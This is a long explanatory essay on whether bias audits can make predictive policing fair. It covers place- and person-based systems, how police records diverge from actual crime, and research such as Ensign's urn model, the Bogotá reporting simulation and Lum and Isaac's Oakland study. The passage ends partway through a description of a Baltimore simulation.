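# Can a bias audit make predictive policing fair, or does the discrimination come from policing itself?

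## What predictive policing does and what a bias audit checks

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast crime so that police can act on the forecast. Place-based predictions forecast where and when crime is likely, and commanders use them to direct patrols. Person-based predictions either score individuals or list people judged likely to commit or suffer crime. Police departments in the United States adopted both from about 2009, partly in the hope that a calculation would be fairer than an officer's hunch. Critics said the software was sending police back to the Black and poor neighbourhoods they already watched most closely. Much of the argument since then has been about causes. Some people blame the data or the mathematics and some blame prejudiced officers, and both faults have familiar remedies. Others hold that the inequality comes from policing itself, in which case a forecasting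 tool could pass every test for bias and still discriminate in effect.

### From incident report to patrol

PredPol was for years the most widely used place-based system in the United States. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011 (The Markup, 2021). It is based on the idea that a burglary temporarily raises the chance of another one nearby, either because the same group comes back or because neighbouring houses are easy to enter for the same reason.

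At a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson described how place-based predictive policing works. The software takes the type, place and time of past crimes from incident reports and calls for service. It does not use arrest records. It estimates the risk of a particular crime across the city and marks the riskiest squares, each 500 feet by 500 feet, on a map. Officers then patrol those squares or leave a police car there, on the theory that a visible officer deters crime.

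PredPol later became Geolitica, whose clients have since passed to SoundThinking, a company best known for gunshot detection. SoundThinking's own product, ResourceRouter, works the same way but uses more inputs. Each type of crime has its own risk model, and the company combines crime records with the season, the weather, upcoming events and the locations of liquor establishments, according to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter*. The software produces a patrol plan for each officer's shift. In Worcester, Massachusetts, the plan appears as a box on the officer's computer, inside the officer's normal route. Officers visit the box three times a shift, for 15 minutes each time, according to Worcester Sucks' *What is ResourceRouter?*, an article in a local newsletter. Supervisors can also draw zones by hand, so a box may reflect a sergeant's judgment rather than a forecast.

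Predictions can also prompt responses other than patrols. Risk terrain modelling, another place-based method, scores locations by their physical surroundings, such as bus stops, vacant buildings or petrol stations that stay open late. In Newark, New Jersey, residents used the resulting maps to discuss why gun violence clustered around corner shops, and the project put up street lighting.

### From arrest record to visit

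Person-based systems are rarer, and most of what researchers know about them comes from three American programmes, all now closed. The Los Angeles police ran one of them, Operation LASER. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork inside the department, explains the formula in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A person got five points each for a violent crime on their record, a documented gang affiliation, a prior arrest with a handgun and being on parole or probation. That left the list too long to be useful, so the department added one point for every police contact. Analysts ranked the names and sent bulletins about the people at the top to officers, who had instructions to find, stop and interview them.

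For example, a man on probation whom police have documented as a gang member would start with ten points. Three stops would raise his score to thirteen, even if he had done nothing new, and the higher score would make a fourth stop more likely. This is a feedback loop, in which forecasts direct police and what police then record shapes the next forecasts.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List used a statistical model instead of a points formula. Research had shown that people arrested alongside someone who later became a homicide victim were at higher risk of being killed, and the model ranked people by such links. The first version named 426 people. John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND told the National Academies workshop that these people were about 500 times more likely than the average resident to become homicide victims, but only three of the 405 people killed in the city over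 the next year were on the list. A later version sorted people into five tiers and gave those in the top tier a 27 to 35 percent chance of shooting someone or being shot within 18 months.

The department gave officers little guidance on what to do with the names. Some officers tried to notify everyone on the list, and others stopped listed people when they saw them in the street. In Pasco County, Florida, the response was more uniform and much harsher. The sheriff's office listed about 1,000 "prolific offenders", and its deputies repeatedly visited people it had flagged and their families, often at night.

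### Who uses prediction now, and what they say they gain

The term "predictive policing" has fallen out of use faster than the practice. R Street Institute, an American think tank, finds that standalone products have largely receded while police technology companies include forecasting in wider packages. SoundThinking (2025) reported that the customer base for its ResourceRouter product more than doubled in 2024. The investment firm Transom Capital completed its purchase of SoundThinking in November 2026.

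The US Border Patrol also uses prediction to identify drivers it considers suspicious. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describe a network of cameras that records licence plates far into the country's interior, and an algorithm that flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to stop the car, and the police find a traffic violation to justify the stop. In 2022, sheriff's deputies kept Alek Schott at the roadside for more than an hour while they searched his car, and found nothing. He had driven from Houston for a business meeting and stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. Nobody outside the agency knows how typical his case is. One former agent put the programme's success rate at 85 percent, while a former official from another sector knew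 of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. The agency's parent body says that strict policies and constitutional protections govern the cameras, but declines to give operational details.

404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026) reported that other Border Patrol teams pass tips to local police based on financial records. These cases fall slightly outside the definition of predictive policing, since the agents are guessing what a car is carrying more than what its driver will do later, but they follow the same sequence of record, flag and stop.

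In Britain, the government promotes predictive policing. Its press release of August 2025, *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, set the goal of a crime map covering England and Wales by 2030, to "detect, track and predict" where crimes such as knife attacks will occur. The map is place-based but would use personal data, combining police, council and social services records, including criminal records and the behaviour patterns of known offenders. A second phase followed in April 2026. It includes local pilots that aim to cut the crimes they target by 30 percent, starting with knife crime, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets* (2026). Amnesty International UK, which wants the technology prohibited, counted at least 33 police forces that have already used some form of prediction, 32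 of them for places and 11 for individuals.

Vendors and police chiefs mostly promise efficiency, saying that a short-staffed department can put officers where they will deter the most crime. They also promise fairness and a paper trail. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued that police have always made predictions. In the past, a sergeant sent extra officers wherever he or she expected trouble, and nobody could inspect the sergeant's biases. Ratcliffe argued that a forecast should therefore be compared with that sergeant's judgment, not with an ideal or with no policing at all.

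There is less evidence that predictive policing reduces crime than its marketing suggests. Youngsub Lee of University College London and his colleagues screened 161 studies and found six randomised field tests, with results ranging from no effect to a moderate one. In one of the six, Ratcliffe's experiment in Philadelphia, property crime fell by 31 percent where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, and violent crime did not change. Ratcliffe pointed out that the 31 percent amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. Lee judged that prediction can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about predictive policing.

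### What an auditor looks at

A bias audit checks whether a system's data, outputs or errors differ between groups in ways that a stated standard forbids. R Street wants independent bias audits before any tool goes into use. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, from the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for mandatory independent testing and a ban on systems that fail it. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, which announced the launch of a £75 million national centre in June 2026, promises that police AI models will undergo independent tests for "accuracy and bias".

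To check the data, an auditor looks at which records the system uses and whether any of them stand in for race, as a postcode can in a segregated city. To check the outputs, the auditor looks at who lives in the flagged squares or who gets high scores. Checking errors takes more work, because the auditor has to find out how often the flags were wrong for each group.

The result of a bias audit depends heavily on the stated standard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a city has two districts of 100 squares each, and the software flags 20 squares in Northside and 10 in Southside. Police then record a crime in four of the flagged Northside squares and two of the flagged Southside ones. The system passes if flags must be equally reliable everywhere, since police recorded a crime in one in five flagged squares in both districts, but it fails if both districts must have the same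 share of squares flagged. Both results are calculated correctly. A defender of the system will add that the districts may differ in their base rate, the share of squares in which the predicted crime occurs, and that an accurate forecast would then have to be unequal. A department that preferred equal shares could impose them with a fairness constraint, a condition built into the model or the allocation rule that limits differences between groups.

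A bias audit normally doesn't check whether police record crime evenly across districts, or question the earlier choice of which crimes to predict. The reliability standard in the example measures predictions against recorded crime, so if police record more of what happens in Northside, an audit using that standard will reflect the difference. Ferguson knew of no predictive policing tool for fraud or white-collar crime, and a burglary map can treat every district evenly for burglary without anyone examining the choice to predict burglary rather than those crimes.

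Predictive policing also depends on what officers do with the forecast, which Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, calls the "handoff problem" in the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025). Her example is an officer who concentrates on one part of town because they remember seeing several predictions there. No current forecast points to the area, so an auditor who checked only current forecasts would find nothing wrong. An auditor could also observe the officer and count stops, but would then be auditing the police department rather than the software. Even in this wider audit, auditors usually assume that police are the right response to the predicted risk, and examine only how evenly the department distributes them.

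### Disparity and discrimination

An audit measures disparity, while the public argument is about discrimination. A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is a disparity that wrongs people because of their group, whether or not anyone intends it. According to figures cited by Amnesty International UK, British police carried out 24.5 stops and searches for every 1,000 Black people in the year to March 2023, and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people, a disparity of about four to one. Calling it discrimination also requires explaining what caused it and why that wrongs the people stopped.

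Those steps can help residents or harm them. In the Philadelphia shootings that Ratcliffe studied, over 90 percent of the victims were non-white and more than half were shot within two blocks of home. An accurate map of future shootings there would send police mainly to non-white neighbourhoods. Ratcliffe sees this as a chance to protect people whom the police have served badly. Residents may see it differently if the officers spend their shift searching teenagers, even though the map and the disparity in patrols are the same. The effect on residents therefore depends largely on exposure, meaning how much police presence a person or neighbourhood receives, and on what the officers do there.

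### Three explanations

Under the data explanation, the disparity comes from the records and methods used to make predictions. Police record some crimes because a member of the public told them (reported crime), and others because officers were there to see them (discovered crime). Discovered crime depends on where police patrol, so a model built on it will send patrols where they have already been. SoundThinking accepts this point. Its *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2021) includes a diagram of an "Enforcement Bias Feedback Loop", and the company says it leaves out most minor offences for that reason. If the data explanation is right, better data and methods should shrink the disparity even if the officers and the department stay the same.

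The officer explanation attributes discrimination to individual officers' prejudice or poor judgment. Much of the original enthusiasm for prediction rested on this explanation. *Development of and Concerns Regarding Predictive Policing Practices* (Cutler, 2024) reports supporters' claim that software keeps officers from acting on bias. The explanation can also account for failures, because officers in Los Angeles and Chicago had wide discretion over what to do with the names they were given, and some used that discretion to harass people. If this explanation is right, officers with the same map and the same orders should produce different patterns of stops, and training, supervision or dismissal should narrow the gap.

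The institutional explanation is structural, meaning it appeals to rules, roles, resources and purposes rather than individual prejudice or technical error. The legal scholar Rashida Richardson gave a version of it at the National Academies workshop. She said that racial segregation concentrated social problems in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, which then drew more police, and that the stops and arrests that followed became the crime data. She emphasised the skewed data, so her account also supports the data explanation. The institutional explanation proper adds that even if the records were accurate and the officers fair-minded, a city that responds to poverty and disorder with police would still send them to the same streets, so the disparity should persist.

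These explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to separate even in a single LASER stop. The department told the officer to make a stop, the officer chose whom to approach, and the stop went into the file as a point.

### Two institutional claims

People who say the discrimination comes from policing itself may mean that policing discriminates as it is now organised, through its present laws, priorities, deployment and powers, or that any policing would. The chair of Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council has publicly called policing "institutionally racist", but is presumably not arguing that there should be no police. Amnesty's demand for a ban on prediction tools doesn't depend on the broader claim either, since the ban would leave the officers in place.

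The two claims need different support. Stop rates, deployment records and internal orders from real departments are direct evidence of how policing works now. Even damning evidence of this kind cannot show that every possible police force would do the same, because it comes from particular cities and from forces with particular histories. To show that, a critic needs an argument about what policing is, for instance that enforcing the law by coercion in an unequal society will fall hardest on the people who have least, whatever the rules say. Even that argument depends on inequality in housing, schooling and income, so it leaves open what police would do in a more equal society.

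Abolitionists, who hold that policing should be reduced and finally replaced rather than improved, often assert the broader claim, but they do not need it. It would be enough to show that the existing institution discriminates and that, in practice, reform will not stop it.

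## How police records come to differ from crime

Predictive policing software works from recorded offences. Whether and how an offence is recorded depends on decisions by victims, witnesses and officers, which may vary between neighbourhoods. Two areas with the same amount of crime can therefore have quite different records.

### From offence to record

For a crime to enter police records, someone first has to notice it. A householder will see a broken window the same evening, but a pensioner whose carer quietly overcharges them may never find out. The police then have to learn of the offence, either from a report or by discovering it themselves.

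Many victims don't report crimes to the police. The US government estimates how many through the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a random sample of people aged 12 or over what crimes they have experienced and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes that year. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, think the police won't help or consider it too trivial.

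Reporting also varies with where victims live. In *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, Wang and Thompson (2025) found that police learned of roughly 38 percent of violent crimes against city residents, 43 percent of those against suburban residents, and 51 percent of those against rural residents. The gap was much wider for rape and sexual assault, at 13 percent in cities and 52 percent in rural areas, according to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs.

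An officer must still accept a report before it is recorded as a crime. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, point out that officers who answer a call have wide discretion over whether to log a crime, an infraction or no offence. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and the police tended to accept their reports. The police more often rejected reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes at all.

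Officers then classify the offence, and they can get it wrong by accident or on purpose. The Los Angeles police filed about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which hid a 7 percent rise in violent crime. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Richardson and her co-authors describe commanders who went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which lowers the count of serious crime. They also describe officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas, which raises the count of street arrests.

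Even the race entered in a record can be unreliable, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare groups. Some police forces ask the person, some copy state records and some rely on an officer's impression. Hanna, Denton and colleagues noted in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that a person's recorded race can change between records in the same jurisdiction.

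An arrest, if it happens, is the last step. An example with invented numbers shows how the differences add up. Ashby and Benton each have 100 burglaries and 100 drug sales in a year. Ashby's residents report more of their burglaries, and officers accept more of those reports. Benton has far more patrols, so officers see more drug sales there. The police make arrests for five burglaries in Ashby, three in Benton, and every drug sale they see in either place.

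| | Ashby | Benton |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Burglaries that residents reported | 50 | 30 |
| Burglaries that police recorded | 45 | 24 |
| Drug sales that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Drug sales that police saw and recorded | 2 | 20 |
| Arrests for either offence | 7 | 23 |

A forecast based on recorded burglaries would send most patrols to Ashby. One based on arrests would send most to Benton, which by that measure appears to have more than three times as much crime as Ashby. The two areas look almost the same in total recorded offences, 47 against 44, but only because the errors happen to cancel out.

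*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a neighbourhood much like Benton. It has many immigrants and average crime, but police pay it extra attention and so register more crime there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) gives a mathematical model of the feedback loop that can follow.

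### Drugs, burglary and homicide

Police records are least reliable for drug offences. Buyers and sellers both want to keep the sale secret, so neither is likely to call the police. Neighbours sometimes complain, but police discover most of the recorded offences themselves, and what they discover depends on where they patrol. The victim survey doesn't cover drug sales, so it can't provide a reporting rate for correcting the records.

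Burglary records usually begin with a householder's report, so they depend much less on where police patrol. But Tapp and Coen estimate that only 41 percent of burglaries reached the police in 2024, compared with 75 percent of car thefts and 25 percent of other household thefts. A burglary map based on police records is distorted when the reporting rate differs between neighbourhoods. If every neighbourhood reported 41 percent, the areas with the most burglary would still have the most records. The national survey is too small to show whether the rate differs.

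Police records are most accurate for homicide, because a body is hard to overlook and death certificates provide a second count independent of the police. But even Chicago's 405 homicides in a year are far too few to rank thousands of 500-foot squares. Place-based forecasts therefore need more common offences, whose records are less complete.

Changes in recorded crime over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The FBI's count of violent crime fell by about 5 percent from 2023 to 2024. In the victim survey, the number of violent crimes that people said had reached the police rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, attributes some of the difference to definitions and warns that recorded crime can fall because fewer people report it. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the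 Nation, 2025* (2026), with data from about 87 percent of police agencies, estimates that violent crime fell by a further 9.3 percent. Police records alone cannot show how much of that drop came from changes in reporting.

### Records from departments that broke the law

Ashby and Benton could have unequal records even if every officer obeyed the law. Richardson and her co-authors studied places where police had broken the law. They looked for jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing and where an official investigation, court order or settlement had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They found 13 where the two overlapped in time, and compared the dates of the misconduct with what they could learn about the software's data. In nine, records from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive system. The evidence for the other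 four was inconclusive.

The clearest case is Chicago, where federal investigators documented unconstitutional police conduct between 2011 and 2016 that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. In the same years the police were running the Strategic Subject List, which relied mostly on arrest records. By 2017 the published data covered 398,684 people, including 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30. More than a third of them all had no history of arrest or of being a crime victim, yet almost 70 percent of that group had a high risk score.

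The link in New Orleans is less direct. Federal investigators found unlawful stops, searches and arrests there between 2005 and 2011, and in 2012 the city began using software from the data company Palantir. According to officials' presentation slides, the software drew on police reports, calls for service and the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone. City documents described the people the software linked to violent or gang crime as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same group that police had targeted disproportionately. Richardson and colleagues take the match as a sign of tainted data, but concede that it could have other explanations, such as that violence in the city may have fallen most heavily on young Black men.

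In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found that the sheriff's office had made racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. The sheriff had no known predictive system, but Mesa, a city in the county, bought PredPol in 2016 and used a regional database containing the sheriff's records. Nobody has confirmed that those records reached PredPol, which says it excludes traffic citations. The misconduct could also have affected the forecasts by leaving crimes unreported, which a vendor cannot correct by filtering data. Federal investigators said the misconduct had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crime.

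The study therefore shows that tainted records were available to these systems, and that Chicago's system very probably used them. It does not measure how much the records changed any forecast. That would require running the same model with and without the suspect records, and few departments or vendors disclose enough for an outsider to try. The figure of nine out of 13 also can't be generalized to all police departments, because the researchers picked departments with documented misconduct.

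They found that none of the settlements and court orders restricted the use of data from the unlawful period. This matters for remedies whatever the size of the effect, because a court could order a department to stop making illegal searches and still let the department use the records of those searches in its software.

### Do victims' reports avoid the problem?

Vendors usually respond by leaving arrests out of their data. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the maker of HunchLab, a rival product, also relied on reports from victims. This approach has some merit, because a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol car was nearby. A trial of hot-spot patrols in Pittsburgh focused on serious violent crime, and *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) notes that police presence affects the reporting of such offences less than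 the reporting of other crimes.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this defence in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They needed a city where they knew the true amount of crime, so they simulated one, based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Across the districts, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims of crime in the previous half-year, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had told the police.

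The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes and matched each district's total to the survey. They then deleted crimes at random until only the reported share remained. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Both models used the same kind of earthquake-derived mathematics as PredPol. Each model picked the 50 riskiest one-kilometre squares, about 6 percent of the city, on each of 189 days. The researchers repeated the whole exercise 50 times.

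The model trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave too few to districts where few victims reported and too many to districts where many did. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. It received about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, received 26 percent too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy before this second model would flag it.

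Since the models had the same form as the process that generated the crimes, nearly all of this error came from the missing reports. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes in each square, made similar errors. A bias audit that compared the forecast for Usaquén with recorded crime would not detect the error, because the unreported crimes would be missing from both.

The Bogotá study shows that victims' reports can misdirect patrols, but not that they do so along racial lines, because the researchers had no data on race. They also found no clear pattern by class. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, and the districts with too many hot spots ranged from middle-class to poor. A press article listed by Just Tech was headlined "Predictive Policing Is Still Racist—Whatever Data It Uses", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

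Whether the error varies by race in an American city depends on who calls the police there, and the research that Akpinar and colleagues review is mixed. One study found that the police learned of 44 percent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. Reporting at those rates would make Black neighbourhoods look relatively more violent than they are. But in Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A forecast based on their reports would understate crime there, and victims might get less protection.

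Callers can also be prejudiced. Richardson and her co-authors cite white residents who called the police on Black people for barbecuing in a park. They also cite New York research which found that complaints about noise and similar nuisances rose faster in lower-income, non-white neighbourhoods with the largest inflows of white residents. Those complaints were three times as likely to end in a summons or arrest as complaints in neighbourhoods without such an inflow. Such calls distort a map of minor disorder more than a map of burglary. In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Kristian Lum and William Isaac wrote that the balance between community bias and police bias is unknown and probably varies with the type of crime.

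### What corrections can recover

Victims' reports are a better input than arrests for forecasting burglary or robbery, because they depend less on where officers patrol and whom they choose to stop. They are still affected by who reports crimes and which reports officers accept. Almost no other data can replace arrests for drug sales, so a vendor that drops arrests has to stop forecasting those offences.

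A department could also delete records from periods of known misconduct. That would remove false arrests, but it wouldn't add the complaints that commanders talked victims out of making. The department could do this only after someone had exposed the misconduct, which took years in New Orleans and Chicago.

Victim surveys look more promising, since they count crimes that the police never heard about. If victims report 20 percent of the crime in a district, an analyst can divide the district's forecast by 0.2. Akpinar and her co-authors tried this in their simulation. The correction gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often put them in the wrong squares.

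Suppose, for example, that two squares in that district each have ten crimes, and by chance victims report one crime in the first square and three in the second. Dividing by the district's reporting rate of 0.2 gives estimates of five and 15. The total of 20 is correct, but the patrol goes to the second square even though both had ten crimes. To fix this, a city would need a separate reporting rate for each square, which would require representative surveys in hundreds of small areas. The questions would have to change too, because surveys generally record where victims live rather than where the crime took place.

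Even national surveys can produce unstable estimates. In the American survey, the share of robberies reported to the police jumped from 42 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in 2024. Only half the usual sample answered the standard questionnaire in 2024, because the government was testing a new one on the other half. Jeff Asher shows in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* that the margins of error for violent crime were unusually wide that year. An analyst who used the 2024 rate to correct a city's robbery count would estimate about 40 percent fewer robberies than one who applied the 2023 rate to the same records.

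Some recent research aims for less than a full correction. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flagging any that look unusual. The paper states that this does not estimate missing crime. An analyst would still have to find out whether a flagged area reports crime differently or has different crime.

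Other studies still leave the problem out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, treats recorded crime as all crime and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. The paper lists both as limitations. Because the rate does not vary, the simulation could not produce the kind of error that Akpinar and her co-authors found in Bogotá.

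Police conduct can also change how often people report crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, tracks true crime and reported crime separately, because people who trust the police more may report more even when crime stays the same. A real police department sees only the reports. If it won back residents' trust, recorded crime could rise, and its software might recommend more patrols in the neighbourhoods where relations had improved.

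## How predictions and patrols feed each other

New data doesn't reliably correct errors in police records over time, because patrols produce part of that data and the old records determine where patrols go. Earthquake research, the source of PredPol's mathematics, doesn't have this problem. Seismographs pick up an earthquake wherever it happens, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out, while police can watch only a few places at once.

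### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, reduces the loop to one officer who patrols one of two areas each day. Each past record is a ball in an urn, coloured by area. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. An area's chance of a patrol is therefore its share of all past records, and each discovered crime increases that share.

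Suppose Eastside starts with six records and Westside with four, and the officer has a 50 percent chance of discovering a crime on a visit to either. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so each area should get half of them. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Eastside records | Westside records | Chance of an Eastside patrol | Officer goes to | Crime discovered? |
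|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 60% | Eastside | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 64% | Eastside | No |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 64% | Westside | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 58% | Eastside | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 62% | Eastside | Yes |

On the sixth morning Eastside has nine of the 14 records and a 64 percent chance of a patrol. Westside could have caught up, but Eastside was more likely to gain records. On the first day, Eastside's chance of gaining one was 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5) and Westside's was 20 percent (0.4 × 0.5). On average, then, 60 percent of new records come from Eastside, the same share it started with. The new data confirm the old imbalance even though the two areas have the same amount of crime.

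Over many rounds, Eastside's share settles at a level drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With six and four, the final share averages 60 percent and lands between about 45 and 75 percent roughly two times in three. With 600 and 400, it will almost certainly end within five points of 60 percent. A department with years of lopsided records would therefore keep patrolling in nearly the same proportions and never learn that the areas were alike, though it would find out fairly soon if it chose where to patrol each day by tossing a fair coin.

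### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose the two areas start with equal records, but the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to Eastside and 11 percent of visits to Westside. Westside should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 percent. If it currently gets a share x of them, its expected share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

Westside's share of new records is always larger than its share of patrols, unless one area already has all the patrols. With half the patrols, Westside produces 52.4 percent of new records, which matches its share of crime. But with 52.4 percent of the patrols it produces 54.8 percent of new records, and with 60 percent of the patrols it produces 62 percent. Its extra crime counts twice, first by attracting more patrols and then by giving each patrol more to find. Ensign and colleagues prove that Westside eventually gets every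 patrol, even though Eastside has nearly as much crime.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. On the model's average path, Westside's share would reach 90 percent only after both areas' records had grown more than a billionfold, which no police department will ever see. The drift is much faster if the areas differ more, or if the system trains only on recent records, as PredPol does. The proof shows which way patrols drift, but a department would need its own numbers to work out how far they would drift in five years.

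### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by leaving some discovered crimes out of the records. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other area's colour. If Eastside gets 90 percent of the patrols, the second ball is Eastside's colour 90 percent of the time, so the department discards nine in ten discoveries from Eastside and one in ten from Westside. The chance that a day's patrol goes to Eastside and the department would keep a discovery made there is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. For Westside it is 0.1 × 0.9, also 9 percent. Any remaining difference in the records comes from how much crime the officer finds per visit.

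Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. A department could also keep every record and weight each one this way, which would waste less data.

Either form of the correction works only if the department knows each area's chance of being patrolled and that chance is above zero. In the urn, every area's chance is above zero as long as there is a ball of each colour. PredPol picks the squares with the highest predicted risk, so a square just below the cut-off may get no directed patrol. Weighting cannot recover crimes that went undiscovered because no one was there.

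Adding reported crime weakens the loop, because residents of both areas report crime no matter where the officer goes. If the reports reflect true crime and the system weights them equally with discovered crimes, the paper's formula puts Westside's final share of patrols at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. If Westside had twice as much crime as Eastside, it would end up with 73 percent of the patrols when it should have 67. Reports therefore keep one area from getting all the patrols but leave some distortion, and Ensign and colleagues would still discount discovered crimes but not reported ones.

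Real reports are less helpful than the model's because reporting rates differ between places and may also depend on policing. In *Human in the Loop*, a dissertation on predictive algorithms, Isaac (2018) cites a study of 26 large American cities in which having 10 percent more officers per head was associated with a 1.5 percent rise in the reporting rate for household thefts.

### Drug records in Oakland

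The best-known demonstration is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which predates the urn model and is the article that the AI Incident Database reposted. Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime in Oakland, California, that didn't come from the police, so they applied the results of a 2011 national health survey on drug use to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for every 150-metre square.

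Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But in police records for 2010, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal. The algorithm reproduced this disparity from the existing data without any feedback, because its forecasts did not yet affect the records.

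In a second run, they added feedback by assuming that patrols would find 20 percent more crime in the flagged squares, and they included those extra crimes in the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between flagged squares and the rest grew wider than it had in the first run. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the run shows how the algorithm would respond to extra discoveries but not how many there would be.

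Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drugs because a health survey existed to compare with police records. Lum also wrote that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Lum added that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same data. Isaac later cited emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime.

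These replies are convincing for drug offences, but they don't justify applying the twofold disparity to burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims. The Oakland study is evidence of what would happen if a department used such software for offences its own officers discover.

Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to test their correction. They compared the neighbourhood with the most drug records, 609, to a randomly chosen one with seven. The health-survey estimate put drug use in the first at only about 1.6 times that in the second, so the first should have received 61 percent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share of patrols moved towards 100 percent with the uncorrected urn and towards 61 percent with the corrected one.

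Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 simulations of PredPol's algorithm, each covering a year. Its allocations swung widely from run to run. With the correction, they were still noisy but varied around the right share. In all these tests, the researchers assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. They warn that the correction might not work without that assumption.

### Predictive policing against hot-spot maps in Baltimore

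Unlike the Oakland study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Samin Semsar and colleagues, compared the software with what police would have done otherwise. Using Baltimore's crime records, they ran PredPol's algorithm against traditional hot-spot mapping, which smooths past crimes into a map of dense and sparse areas and gives every crime in the period the same weight. One version of the map used the past month of records, and another used at least a year, like PredPol.

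The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers would detect 75 percent of crimes and three 87.5 percent. Detected crimes went into the next day's forecast. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and forecasts with or without crimes that residents reported.

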